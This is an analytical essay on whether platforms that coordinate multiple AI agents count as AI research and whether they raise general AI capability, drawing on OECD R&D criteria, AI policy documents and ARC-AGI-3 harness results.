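# Do Platforms for Coordinating AI Agents Advance General AI Capability?

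## What a coordination platform for AI agents is

A coordination platform for AI agents is software that lets several agents divide a task, exchange messages, share files or memory, and combine their results. Developers use these platforms to run many web searches at once, rewrite large codebases, and look for security flaws. Since 2025, the companies that train the leading AI models have also been building coordination platforms into their own products. People disagree about whether work on these platforms counts as AI research, and whether the platforms make AI more capable in general or only use more computation to run existing models. Much of this disagreement comes from imprecise terms.

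### Models, agents and scaffolds

A coordination platform is built on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model handles text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Developers pay by the token, so a token count roughly indicates how much computation a system has used. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at a time. This limit, called its context window, is one of the main reasons for using more than one agent.

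An agent is a model that runs in a loop instead of answering once and stopping. It picks an action, such as a web search or a command on a computer, and uses the result to pick the next action. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering report from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines agents in nearly the same way, as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

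The code that runs the loop is called the scaffold, or harness. It passes the model's commands to the tools, stores files and memory, and controls what goes back into the context window. Some companies sell ready-made scaffolds. Google's *Building the agentic future* (2026) describes a service in which one request starts an agent inside an isolated Linux environment, where it can run code and return to its saved files later. A scaffold doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers set by training), which is why one can ask whether a better scaffold counts as better AI. In practice, the scaffold and model are less separate, since Google says it optimised this harness and its Gemini models together.

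*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) formally describes an agent system as S = (*A*, *E*, *C*, Ω). *A* is the set of agents, *E* is the environment they share, and *C* is the communication topology, meaning who can send messages to whom. Ω is the orchestration policy, which determines how outputs are combined, whether an orchestrator can overrule a worker, whether memory survives from one round to the next, and when the work stops. A system is single-agent if *A* contains one agent and multi-agent if it contains more.

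Every agent in such a system repeats the same cycle. Its decision function π turns the history *h* of what it has done and seen so far into an action, α = π(*h*). The environment returns an observation, *o* = *E*(α), and the scaffold appends the pair (α, *o*) to the history. In the paper's example, an agent searches for "pandas" and finds five files, and that entry is in the model's input when it chooses the next tool call. Once the history outgrows the context window, the scaffold has to shorten it.

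A single agent therefore has one history, and each step can draw on all of it, even when the agent uses tools or criticises its own drafts. When several agents work together, each has only part of the history, and it learns what another has found only through a message or a file, usually much shorter than the work behind it. Kim and colleagues call the resulting loss a coordination tax. But several agents can pursue different lines of work at once, and in their experiments the kind of task largely determined whether this benefit outweighed the loss.

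I would quibble with one thing.

For questions about coordination, a multi-agent system is better defined as two or more model instances, at least one of which reads what another has produced. The looser definition, "more than one agent", would include ten copies of a model that answer a question in isolation while a script counts their answers.

### One task from start to finish

Anthropic's Research feature follows the usual sequence. Suppose a user asks it for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, one of Anthropic's test questions.

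The request goes to an orchestrator, which splits the task, assigns the parts and merges the results. An orchestrator can be an ordinary program, but here it is a lead agent. It writes a plan and saves it to a separate memory, because the system truncates any context longer than 200,000 tokens and the plan could be lost. It then starts subagents, typically three to five at once, and gives each an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of its part of the task.

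The boundaries between subagents' tasks matter. When Anthropic first let its lead agent write instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent researched the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's searches on 2025 supply chains.

The subagents work in parallel, each in its own context window, and do not communicate with one another. Each one searches, assesses the results, searches again, and returns a condensed version of its findings to the lead agent. The lead agent waits for all of them to finish, so one slow subagent can delay the whole search. The lead agent then merges the findings and either starts another round or ends the search.

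On other platforms, agents pass work through shared files. The agent teams feature of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code gives each agent a mailbox, which is a file on the user's disk, and gives the team a shared task list. Each task is marked pending, in progress or completed. An agent can't claim a task until the task's prerequisites are completed, and a file lock prevents two agents from claiming the same one. Programmers have used job queues like this for decades, but having language models do the jobs is new.

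Platforms then check the work. Research has a citation agent that matches claims in the finished report to their sources, a fairly narrow check. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a fuller version, in which a verifier compares each draft with stated criteria and either accepts it or returns it with reasons, until a draft is accepted or the attempts run out. The quality of the check depends on the criteria, because a verifier told only to check that the output is good will approve almost anything. *Google зібрала ШІ-агентів у команди*, from the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна, reports that reviewers in Google's Teamwork system work through an answer from scratch, without relying on the first agent's reasoning.

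In research tasks, the platform merges the workers' results before checking them, but the order varies by task. In a large code migration, each worker can test its own part before the orchestrator joins the parts and tests the whole.

### Who can write to whom

Kim and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into four arrangements. In the table, *n* is the number of worker agents and *k* is the maximum number of steps each may take. The third column shows roughly how the number of model calls grows, and the last column shows the communication overhead they measured, relative to a single agent.

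| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | Model calls | How the answer comes about | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each worker reports to an aggregator | *n* × *k* | The aggregator joins the outputs without comparing them | 58% |
| Centralized | The orchestrator and each worker | *n* × *k* per round | The orchestrator directs and merges | 285% |
| Decentralized | Every agent and every other agent | *n* × *k* per debate round | The agents reach a consensus | 263% |
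| Hybrid | The orchestrator and workers, plus some workers among themselves | *n* × *k* per round, plus peer exchanges | The orchestrator merges after the workers confer | 515% |

In the independent arrangement, workers run in parallel but never communicate. It is useful mainly as a control, because it helps an experimenter separate the benefit of many attempts from the benefit of communication. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) describes xAI's Grok 4 Heavy as several instances working on the same task at once, which is close to this arrangement. Anthropic's Research system, by contrast, is centralized.

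*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with a decentralized system, in which two agents move through a maze and neither is in charge. Each agent receives a copy of the map with about half the cells hidden, and they may move only when both agree. They also have to settle how to name a square. In one exchange, an agent gave coordinates as row and column while its partner used column and row.

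Claude Code's agent teams are hybrid, since a lead agent assigns tasks and the workers can also message one another by name. In its 2026 guide to coordination patterns, Anthropic uses "agent teams" for a different topology, in which long-running workers cannot easily share findings midway. Because the same label can cover different topologies, it is safer to classify platforms by which agents can write to which. The guide also lists a message bus, where agents subscribe to topics and a router delivers matching messages, and shared state, where all agents read and write a common store with no coordinator.

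### Four things that go by the name of platform

Communication protocols do the least of the four. They set a format that lets separately built programs connect. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives a model access to outside tools, and a single agent can use it without any other agents. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), from 2025, is for messages between agents. Kim and colleagues distinguish communication (passing messages) from coordination (directing effort), and a protocol provides only communication. A protocol alone would not have helped the two agents with the swapped coordinates, because they could already exchange messages.

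A developer framework is a kit for building multi-agent systems. Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Understanding Multi-Agent LLM Frameworks*, divide the main ones by how they organise control. In graph-based frameworks such as LangGraph, the developer defines the workflow in advance as a set of steps and permitted connections, and the agents follow it. Role-based frameworks such as AutoGen and CrewAI give each agent a written role, and much of the division of labour emerges as agents delegate tasks. In the third type, such as Google DeepMind's Concordia, agents influence one another only through a shared simulated world. Orogat and colleagues found that framework-level design decisions could make a system more than 100 times slower.

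Some platforms are finished products, so users don't have to build the coordination system themselves. In Claude Code, a user describes a task and asks for teammates, and the software creates and coordinates them. Google (2026) offers Teamwork inside Antigravity, its development environment, for teams of agents that work on a problem for hours or days.

Shared environments give agents a place to work and leave most of the organisation to them. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave 45 agents a virtual machine each, a common forum and the same instruction to find vulnerabilities in 15 software projects. A separate arbiter agent ruled on the submissions. In another experiment, they gave agents a forum and a code repository and asked them to make a computer game. The AI Village, which Kozobarich describes as an outside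 observer in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, gives its agents a group chat, email and shared documents.

Only the finished products plainly meet the whole definition of a coordination platform. A framework meets it once someone has built a system with it, and a shared environment meets it if the agents divide the work themselves. A protocol is just a component of a platform. An argument about "platforms" that holds for one of these may well not apply to the others.

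### From frameworks to products

The first wave of language-model frameworks came in 2023. MetaGPT assigned agents the jobs of a software company, and AutoGen, from Microsoft researchers, offered a general toolkit for building agents that converse. Developers specified the division of labour by hand, in prompts and code. MCP and A2A followed over the next two years. In August 2025, Epoch AI reported that Claude Research, Claude Code and Grok 4 Heavy used multi-agent designs, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were advertising jobs that called for multi-agent expertise. Much of the coordination still relied on hand-written roles, but Epoch AI expected these to become less common as companies trained models to start and coordinate other instances on their own.

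In 2026 the agent team became a product category. By November, Rijo (2026) had defined the term in *Agent team*, for readers of an advertising trade site, as agents that split one goal, claim work from a shared list and message each other, usually under a lead. According to Anthropic's documentation, agent teams in Claude Code are still experimental and off by default, and Anthropic wrote in August that true multi-agent systems "are still in their infancy". It said that agents do well when one can treat another as a tool with a defined input and output, but struggle when they have to deal with each other as lasting peers. Not every new agent product is a coordination platform. Free Press Journal's *Perplexity Launches 'Teammates', Always-On AI Agents For Work* covers three always-on assistants but describes only Perplexity's as working together, and mentions no such feature in OpenAI's Dots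 or Anthropic's Claude Duet.

### Two questions

Whether building a coordination platform counts as AI research is a separate question from whether the platform makes AI more capable in general, meaning across many unrelated tasks, including tasks the system was not built for. For example, a careful study of why agents fail to cooperate might be research but leave every system as capable as before, while a routine piece of engineering might enable existing models to do more.

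For a researcher choosing projects, classification affects where to publish and which jobs the work leads to. The work's effect on capability matters more to someone who wants to avoid hastening more powerful AI, because a capability gain is the same size whatever the work is called. Laboratories have a financial interest in that effect. If the gains come mostly from extra tokens, laboratories can buy more tokens without building elaborate coordination, but if coordination itself adds something, it deserves engineers and training runs.

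A funder that supports only AI research has to decide whether a coordination platform is eligible, and one that funds safety work also needs to know whether it would be funding capability by accident. Lawmakers who regulate "AI research" must specify whether that includes connecting existing models. If they require only that each model be tested alone before release, the tests could miss abilities that appear only when many copies run together.

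## Whether building one counts as AI research

People who disagree about whether building a coordination platform is AI research are often answering different questions. Some doubt that the work is research at all. Others accept that it is research but think it belongs to software engineering. Some use "AI research" loosely, for anything that makes AI more capable. Each of these questions has its own test, and the same piece of work can pass one and fail another.

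### Is it research?

Governments want to know how much their countries spend on research, so statisticians have had to define it. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the standard reference, defines research and experimental development (R&D) as creative and systematic work that aims to increase the stock of knowledge and to devise new applications of it.

A project must meet all five of the following criteria. It must be novel, which for a company means that the findings are new to the company and not already in use in its industry. Copying and reverse engineering don't count. It must be creative, starting from ideas that are not obvious. Routine changes don't qualify, but a new method for a routine job can. It must be uncertain, so that nobody can say at the outset exactly what the results will be or how much time and money it will take. It must be systematic, with a plan, a budget and records.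 Its results must be transferable or reproducible, so that other people could use or repeat them. A project can meet this last criterion even if the company keeps the results secret or the experiment fails.

The OECD also requires a software project to depend on a scientific or technological advance and to aim to resolve a scientific or technological uncertainty. A new programming language or a more efficient algorithm based on a new technique can qualify. A business application built with known methods and existing tools cannot qualify, and using existing software for a new purpose is not in itself an advance.

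It is hard to say whether building a coordination platform counts as research, because these platforms mostly combine things that already exist. The best guidance on combinations comes from the British tax authority, HMRC, whose rules appear in the February 2025 draft of the OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement*. Under those rules, combining standard technologies can be R&D if a competent professional could not readily work out how to make the combination do its intended job. The company has to show that routine ways of assembling the parts would not have worked. It is not enough that the whole system is complicated or that customers might not buy it.

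By this standard, whether building a platform counts as research probably depends on when it was built. When the first language-model frameworks appeared in 2023, a competent programmer could not have looked up how to divide a task among several models. By 2026 Anthropic had published a guide to the common patterns, and a developer who follows it is closer to assembling known parts, though the finished program might look much the same as one built in 2023.

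The answer also depends on what the software is for. The OECD counts routine software as R&D spending when an R&D project needs it and nobody uses it for anything else. HMRC gives the example of a life-science company that writes a program to record the results of its experiments. So a message queue would count if it were written only for an experiment on agents, but not if it were written for customers.

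### Is it AI?

The Frascati criteria don't determine whether a research project counts as AI research. The OECD sorts R&D into fields by the knowledge a project draws on, the problems it studies, its methods and its applications. But the relevant field, "computer and information sciences", is too broad to separate AI from the rest of computing.

A more direct test is whether the work belongs to a recognised branch of AI. Researchers in one such branch have studied how to coordinate agents for decades. In 1980, the computer scientist Reid Smith published the contract net protocol, which has the same basic structure as a modern orchestrator. A manager announces a task, and idle machines assess it and send in bids. The manager awards the contract to the most suitable bidder, which does the work and reports back. The winner can also split its task and announce the parts for bidding. In the 1990s,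 researchers in the same field designed languages that agents could use to send one another requests and commitments. The field has held a joint annual conference on autonomous agents and multiagent systems since 2002, and the preprint server arXiv has a separate category for it.

Building a coordination platform is part of AI by subject, but that doesn't by itself make it AI research. A pharmacist who fills a prescription works with chemistry but does no chemical research, and a company that installs a textbook protocol adds nothing to the field the protocol came from. The work can also belong to another field. Orogat and colleagues treat multi-agent frameworks as software systems and measure response time and throughput alongside accuracy, much as an engineer might test a database.

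### Does it make AI more capable?

On the loosest reading, work counts as AI research if it aims to make AI systems more capable, or if it does so. Work can meet one of these tests without meeting the other. An engineer who only wanted to cut delays can end up with agents that complete more tasks, and a team that set out to make agents more capable can fail. A funder can ask about the aim before the work starts, but nobody knows the effect until later.

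A definition of AI research that includes anything that makes AI systems more capable is too broad. A laboratory that buys more chips makes its systems more capable, but hardly anyone would call the purchase research.

### Five cases

The table applies these tests to five kinds of work. The last column concerns the effect of the work taken alone.

| Work | Frascati criteria | Part of AI by subject | Aims at capability | Effect on capability |
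|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message queue for agents | Fails, unless an R&D project needs it | No, distributed computing | Rarely | Usually small |
| Open protocol | Doubtful | Yes | Indirectly | Depends on what people connect with it |
| Hand-written orchestrator sold as a product | Early prototypes can pass, later versions mostly fail | Yes | Yes, on the product's tasks | Varies with the task |
| Orchestrator trained by reinforcement learning | Probably passes | Yes | Yes | Varies, but changes the model itself |
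| Controlled study of when teams help | Passes | Yes | Not directly | None until someone acts on it |

The message queue is the easiest case, since there is nothing new in it.

A protocol is harder to classify. Agent communication has been a research topic for more than thirty years, so the subject is clearly AI. But much of the work on a protocol is choosing a format and persuading other companies to adopt it. The OECD distinguishes design from R&D because skilled designers usually face little uncertainty about whether they can produce what the project needs. A protocol might qualify as R&D if it had to solve an open problem, such as how an agent can prove whom it is acting for.

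Work on an orchestrator sold as a product can begin as R&D and later stop qualifying. The OECD distinguishes experimental development, which generates new knowledge, from product development, which is the whole path to market. In its example of a new car, testing whether a technology will work in the car is R&D, and that stage ends once the results have been turned into technical recommendations for the rest of the project. Anthropic's early work on duplicated searches in its Research feature seems to belong to the experimental stage, provided that someone planned the tests and kept records. Adding an export button afterwards does not. HMRC makes the same distinction for testing, which counts when its results feed back into development but not when it only confirms that a finished program works.

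Companies may be unable or unwilling to separate research costs from other development costs. The OECD cites Amazon, which told the US securities regulator that any such division of its own costs would be imprecise.

Most people in the field would call the trained orchestrator the clearest example of AI research among the things one could build. In reinforcement learning, a training program rewards the model for good results and adjusts its weights, which produces a different model. The OECD draft, however, treats choosing a model's architecture and performance measures as experimental development at best in most cases, even where practitioners call it research. It also warns that automation may turn much of machine learning into routine work that no longer qualifies. By these criteria, a trained orchestrator and a carefully tested hand-written one are closer in their status as research than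 many AI researchers would say.

The controlled study meets the Frascati criteria most easily. Kim and colleagues kept the prompts, tools and computing budgets the same across 260 configurations and varied the coordination structure and the models. They used the results to derive a rule that identified the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations they had held back. They could not have known the answer in advance, they documented the method, and other teams can repeat it. But the study did not change the capability of the models they tested. If developers use the rule to choose better arrangements, the study will have affected capability indirectly and after a delay.

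Only the trained orchestrator does well on every test, and the queue does badly on nearly all of them. People argue over the other three cases without addressing each other's arguments, because each side can cite a reasonable test that supports its view.

### The argument that it is only engineering

The usual case against calling this work AI research goes roughly as follows.

1. A coordination platform connects existing models and leaves their weights unchanged.
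2. Its builders connect them by known software methods.
3. Connecting existing parts by known methods is engineering.
4. Engineering is not research.
5. So building a coordination platform is not AI research.

Premise 1 is true of hand-written platforms and false of trained orchestrators. It also assumes that work counts as AI only if it changes a model's weights. That would exclude much of the AI work of 1980, including the contract net, which had no weights, and the search and planning programs that people wrote by hand.

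Premise 2 has to be checked case by case. It holds for a developer who follows a published pattern with a ready-made framework. It fails when a competent professional could not have worked out the combination, which is the situation HMRC's rule is meant for. Premise 3 is close to a definition, so disputing it would achieve little.

Premise 4 fails if "research" means R&D, because R&D includes experimental development, which covers much engineering. A defender of the premise can instead use "research" in the narrower sense, which the OECD distinguishes from development. It includes basic research, which seeks knowledge with no particular use in view, and applied research, which seeks it for a practical aim. In this sense, building a new orchestrator is development and the controlled study is research. This position is consistent, but if the OECD is right that most model engineering is at best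 experimental development, the defender must also stop calling much of the work at AI laboratories research.

The common reply is that much of the progress in machine learning has been engineering. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the current wave of AI in 2012, used a type of neural network that dated from the 1980s. Much of what its developers added was scale, through a large set of labelled pictures and efficient code for graphics chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level falls about threefold each year. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for a 7.2-fold reduction, or about two years of progress at that rate. Scher and colleagues call the steady part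 of the trend a "fast grind". A definition of AI research that excluded this steady work would leave out the source of much of the field's progress.

The reply refutes premise 4 as a general rule, but it helps the case for coordination platforms less than its supporters tend to think. Some engineering moved the field forward, but plenty of clever engineering from the same years led nowhere, so the examples don't show that these platforms will advance it. The reply also conflates "progress" with "research". Someone could accept every example and still conclude that engineering matters enormously to AI but isn't research. The two sides would then agree about the facts and differ only over how to use the word "research".

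### How laws and policies draw the line

Existing laws, company policies and treaty proposals treat agent software in different ways.

The European Union's 2024 AI Act has two research exemptions. One covers AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development on any AI system before it goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. The Act doesn't name agent software, but its definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's, which is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A platform with models running in it fits this definition, but a bare message queue does not. The exemptions depend on purpose and timing rather than novelty, so a routine orchestrator is exempt during in-house development, and even a highly original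 one loses the exemption when it goes on sale.

AI companies mention AI research for a different reason, which is that they want to know when their models could do it. Automated research might speed up AI development so much that safeguards can't keep up. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI set its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement at a model that would help each of its researchers as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would, measured against how they worked in 2024. Its "Critical" threshold was essentially fully automated AI research. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its 2025 versions, set a threshold at the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely. Both companies revise these documents often, so the thresholds may have changed.

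In these thresholds, both companies measured AI research by jobs rather than by content, and OpenAI's benchmark was an engineer. If staff at a laboratory spend their days building coordination platforms, a model that could take over that work would count towards the threshold, whether or not a statistician would call it R&D. Both companies also required testing of some agent software. OpenAI's framework explicitly covered deployments of agentic systems that substantially advanced the frontier of capability. Anthropic covered agent software by implication, because it required new tests once six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Elicitation means drawing out an ability that a model already has, and better scaffolds are one way to do it.

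The strictest text is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, who work in the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or would undermine checks on compliance. It lists four kinds:

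- better methods for training general-purpose AI;
- decentralised training that would escape monitoring;
- advances in making AI chips;
- the design of better AI chips.

Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays free.

Agent software isn't on the list. A trained orchestrator for general use could fall under better training methods if the gain were large enough, but a hand-written one involves no training. The article's general wording could still cover it, and the coalition's technical body, which may change the categories, could add it later. Elsewhere in the paper, Scher and colleagues describe any future innovation that makes much better use of inference, the computation spent on running a finished model, as a major risk. A good coordination platform would be such an innovation. Their proposal concentrates on training partly because training is easier to verify,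 and partly because in August 2025 it was not obvious to them that running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, draws a sharper line in its definition of the methods used to create frontier models. The definition covers engineering work such as data curation and spreading training over many chips, which conflicts with the view that engineering falls outside AI research. But it excludes methods that do not change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting. Most hand-written orchestrators consist of prompts and ordinary code, so the definition excludes them but covers trained orchestrators. It in effect incorporates the assumption behind premise 1. The treaty's separate definition of dangerous AI activities is broader and can be amended, and it might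 cover hand-written orchestrators.

### Where the label and the effect come apart

None of these classifications reveals how much a piece of work adds to what AI can do, and the mismatch runs in both directions.

Research can meet the definition of research without adding capability. In one part of their study, Kim and colleagues tested teams of agents on planning tasks in which each step depends on the one before, and every team arrangement they tried did worse than a single agent. This result meets all five Frascati criteria. It implies that developers should not build a team for such tasks, so a developer who had never considered using one would have the same system after reading it.

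Conversely, work that wouldn't be recorded as research can greatly change what a system achieves. Orogat and colleagues found that, with the same underlying model, framework-level design choices could move the success rate of large groups of agents on coordination tasks from below 30% to above 90%. A developer who replaces a poor framework with a good off-the-shelf one has done nothing novel, so the Frascati rules exclude the work as the use of existing tools, even though the agents complete tasks they would otherwise have failed. The experiments don't establish a gain in general capability, because they compare good and bad ways of running a group on tasks built to test coordination.

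## What it means to advance general capability

Someone who says that coordination platforms advance general AI capability could be making any of four claims:

1. A group of agents does better than one run of the same model.
2. The group does better than the same resources would without any communication between instances.
3. It does so across many unrelated tasks.
4. Because the platform exists, the most capable AI arrives sooner than it otherwise would.

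Each claim takes more evidence than the one before it, and it is easy to show an early one and conclude a later one.

### What each claim leaves open

The first claim is very easy to satisfy. Suppose one run of a model fixes 30% of the bugs in a test set, and the software's own tests show whether a fix works. If five copies try every bug without communicating and their successes are independent, at least one copy succeeds on 83% of the bugs (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). Real copies tend to fail on the same bugs, so the true figure would be lower, but probably still well above 30%. Coordination accounts only for any improvement over these five separate copies, so a developer who lets the copies communicate and reports a rise from 30% to 85% has shown the first claim but very little about the second.

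A group can also beat its silent copies on one kind of task and lose to them on another. The agent teams in Kim and colleagues' study did so badly at planning that a good result on web research can't establish claim 3.

Claim 4 is about when advances happen, so benchmark scores alone aren't enough to test it. A platform might help with every kind of task without making any advance happen sooner, because a laboratory would have built the same thing a few months later or because the next model made it redundant. Claim 4 could also be true when claim 3 is false. For example, a platform that was good only at writing training code would be too narrow to satisfy claim 3, but it might still bring forward the next generation of models.

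### One model, two scores

A September 2026 result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games, shows how hard it can be to say what has improved. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and gets no instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal from the effects of its moves. Under the scoring rule in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the test, an AI that takes 100 moves on a level where a typical human tester takes 10 scores (10/100)², or 1%.

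ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives one OpenAI model's scores on a held-back set of these games with two harnesses. Reasoning effort is the setting that controls how much private reasoning the model does.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
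| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets long. Astra's best score is 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, but these come from different effort settings. When both use the same setting, the gap is 36 points at max effort and 45 at high.

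This is context management, without a team of agents. The harnesses differ in what one player remembers, so the result doesn't bear directly even on claim 1. But because the same weights ran under two pieces of software, it is a good case for asking what each contributed. The four claims also have rough counterparts here.

Something like claim 2 holds, because the adapter clearly beat the Standard harness without extra computation. ARC Prize found that adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens on the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that both harnesses solved. The best adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run.

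The games are weaker evidence for claim 3 because they all share one format. Even a large gain on games designed to be unfamiliar may not show up elsewhere. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the same as the model it replaced, although the testing firm has since rebuilt the index.

The adapter in claim 4 relies on API features that OpenAI was already using in its own products. The jump to 99.9% partly reflects when someone enabled those features for this test.

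### Who deserves the credit

Model capability is what a model can do because of its weights. System capability is what it achieves together with its harness, its tools and any other instances. This distinction is imperfect because every model runs with some software around it, even if that is only the Standard harness. Course material from the Stanford AIMS Lab allows for this by letting each row in a table of test results stand for a model, an agent or a combination of model and scaffold.

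ARC Prize argues that a future general AI ought to manage with a minimal harness, and that using one allows a fair comparison between companies. OpenAI had already objected to this approach in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the older GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When reasoning was retained and old material summarised, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so on its account the adapter only restores something the Standard harness removes.

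TNW draws the opposite lesson, that an assembled system scored 99.9% while OpenAI sells a model. In practice, people conflate the system with the model. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as crediting the model with beating the human baseline on 96% of levels, but that figure comes from a run with the adapter.

I would attribute most of the gain to the model. With the Standard harness held fixed, replacing Sol with Astra raised the score on the held-back games from 7.8% to 62.7%. Sol with the better settings got 38.3% on the public games, which are easier, so the older model with good software still scored lower than the newer one with poor software. But there is no principled way to divide the gain between model and harness, because it needed both and how much a harness adds depends on the model inside it.

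### Do scaffolds reveal ability or create it?

The same question comes up in general form as elicitation against creation. Creation gives the system an ability that the model lacked. Those who think that scaffolds only elicit tend to argue like this:

1. A scaffold leaves the model's weights unchanged.
2. It only selects what the model reads and which of its outputs to keep.
3. So the system can do nothing that the model could not already do.

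Saying that a model "could" produce a result is useful only if it means that the model would produce it from a reasonable prompt in a reasonable number of attempts. A language model gives some probability, however tiny, to every possible string of text, including a correct proof of every provable theorem. Without those limits, even a very weak model would already have every ability that can be written down.

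The main objection to the useful version comes from the theory of computation. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, which limits how many sequential steps it can carry out per token. For example, a transformer might be given a long list of instructions for rearranging five cups and asked for their final order. Assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can do this for lists of every length if it must answer immediately. The task is easy if it can write down the order after each instruction and read it back. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that, with enough intermediate steps, transformers can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

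So step 3 is false if "the model" means a single pass through the network, because a loop that feeds the output back in lets the system compute things that a single pass cannot.

This result gives limited support to the case for coordination platforms, because a single agent that writes out its reasoning already gets the same benefit. With enough memory, it could play every member of a team in turn. The theorem also shows only what some setting of the weights could compute, and training may never have found that setting. People who hold the elicitation view usually accept the point about intermediate steps, but they count written reasoning as part of the model and call it a one-time gain. They think a scaffold can't supply the judgement to pick a hypothesis worth testing. Their critics reply that much research combines ideas already in the literature, and that a scaffold that finds the right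 papers and loads them for the model supplies much of what that research needs. I suspect both are right about different kinds of research.

Astra's higher score looks like elicitation. The adapter contains no information about the games, and the model could use its retained reasoning without learning anything new. The clearest cases of creation involve equipment. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Tom Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which several instances of GPT-4 searched the web, planned chemical syntheses and sent instructions to a liquid-handling robot. The robot let the system move liquids, which no prompt would get a text model to do by itself.

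Whether a gain from scaffolding is called an advance in general capability makes little difference to anyone testing a model for dangerous abilities. Davidson and colleagues advise testers to use the best scaffolds available and to treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since someone may build a better scaffold later.

### Scaffolds built for the test

A system can score well because a person solved the hard part of the task and built the solution into the scaffold. In a deliberately extreme example, ARC Prize published a harness that scores 100% on every public ARC-AGI-3 game by replaying human players' moves, so its score is not evidence of the model's ability.

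*ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two kinds of overfitting that can make scores misleading. Task-specific overfitting occurs when someone builds or trains a system for particular games they have already seen. Domain-specific overfitting occurs when someone builds strategies for this type of game in general, which raises the score without improving anything else.

ARC Prize also tested how well such work transfers to new games. It hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, then ran the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. In a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. In BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. Neither game was among the three, so the harness seems to have transferred to some new games but not others. That falls well short of generality,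 but ARC Prize's conclusion that performance on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones still seems slightly too strong.

Some harnesses change while they run. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compares versions of a system on ARC-AGI-3. One could revise its memory, and another could also revise its skills and tools. A third kept its harness fixed, to separate the effect of revision from that of extra computation. Revising the harness clearly helped, but the experiments used the 25 public games, which ARC Prize does not accept as evidence of progress towards general AI.

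ARC Prize still considers harness research economically valuable and expects its most general ideas to end up inside models. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to reason step by step. ARC Prize says this began as software wrapped around GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1. A scaffold whose ideas are later built into models has a stronger case under claim 4 than it would on its scores alone.

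### How to measure generality

For models, one of the main measures is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. It estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together. In simplified form,

expected score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*)),

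where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The published scale has no natural zero. As *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains, it is fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and its benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing.

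Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and acknowledges that a single number oversimplifies. It is still disputed whether the benchmarks measure one thing. *One Capability or Many* (2026) reports that structural and predictive validity tests give conflicting results for economic benchmarks.

The index compares models. A comparable test of a platform would run the same model on the whole range of benchmarks twice, once alone and once inside the platform. If the platform raised scores only on coding, for example, the separate results would show that the gain was limited to coding, even if the combined score went up.

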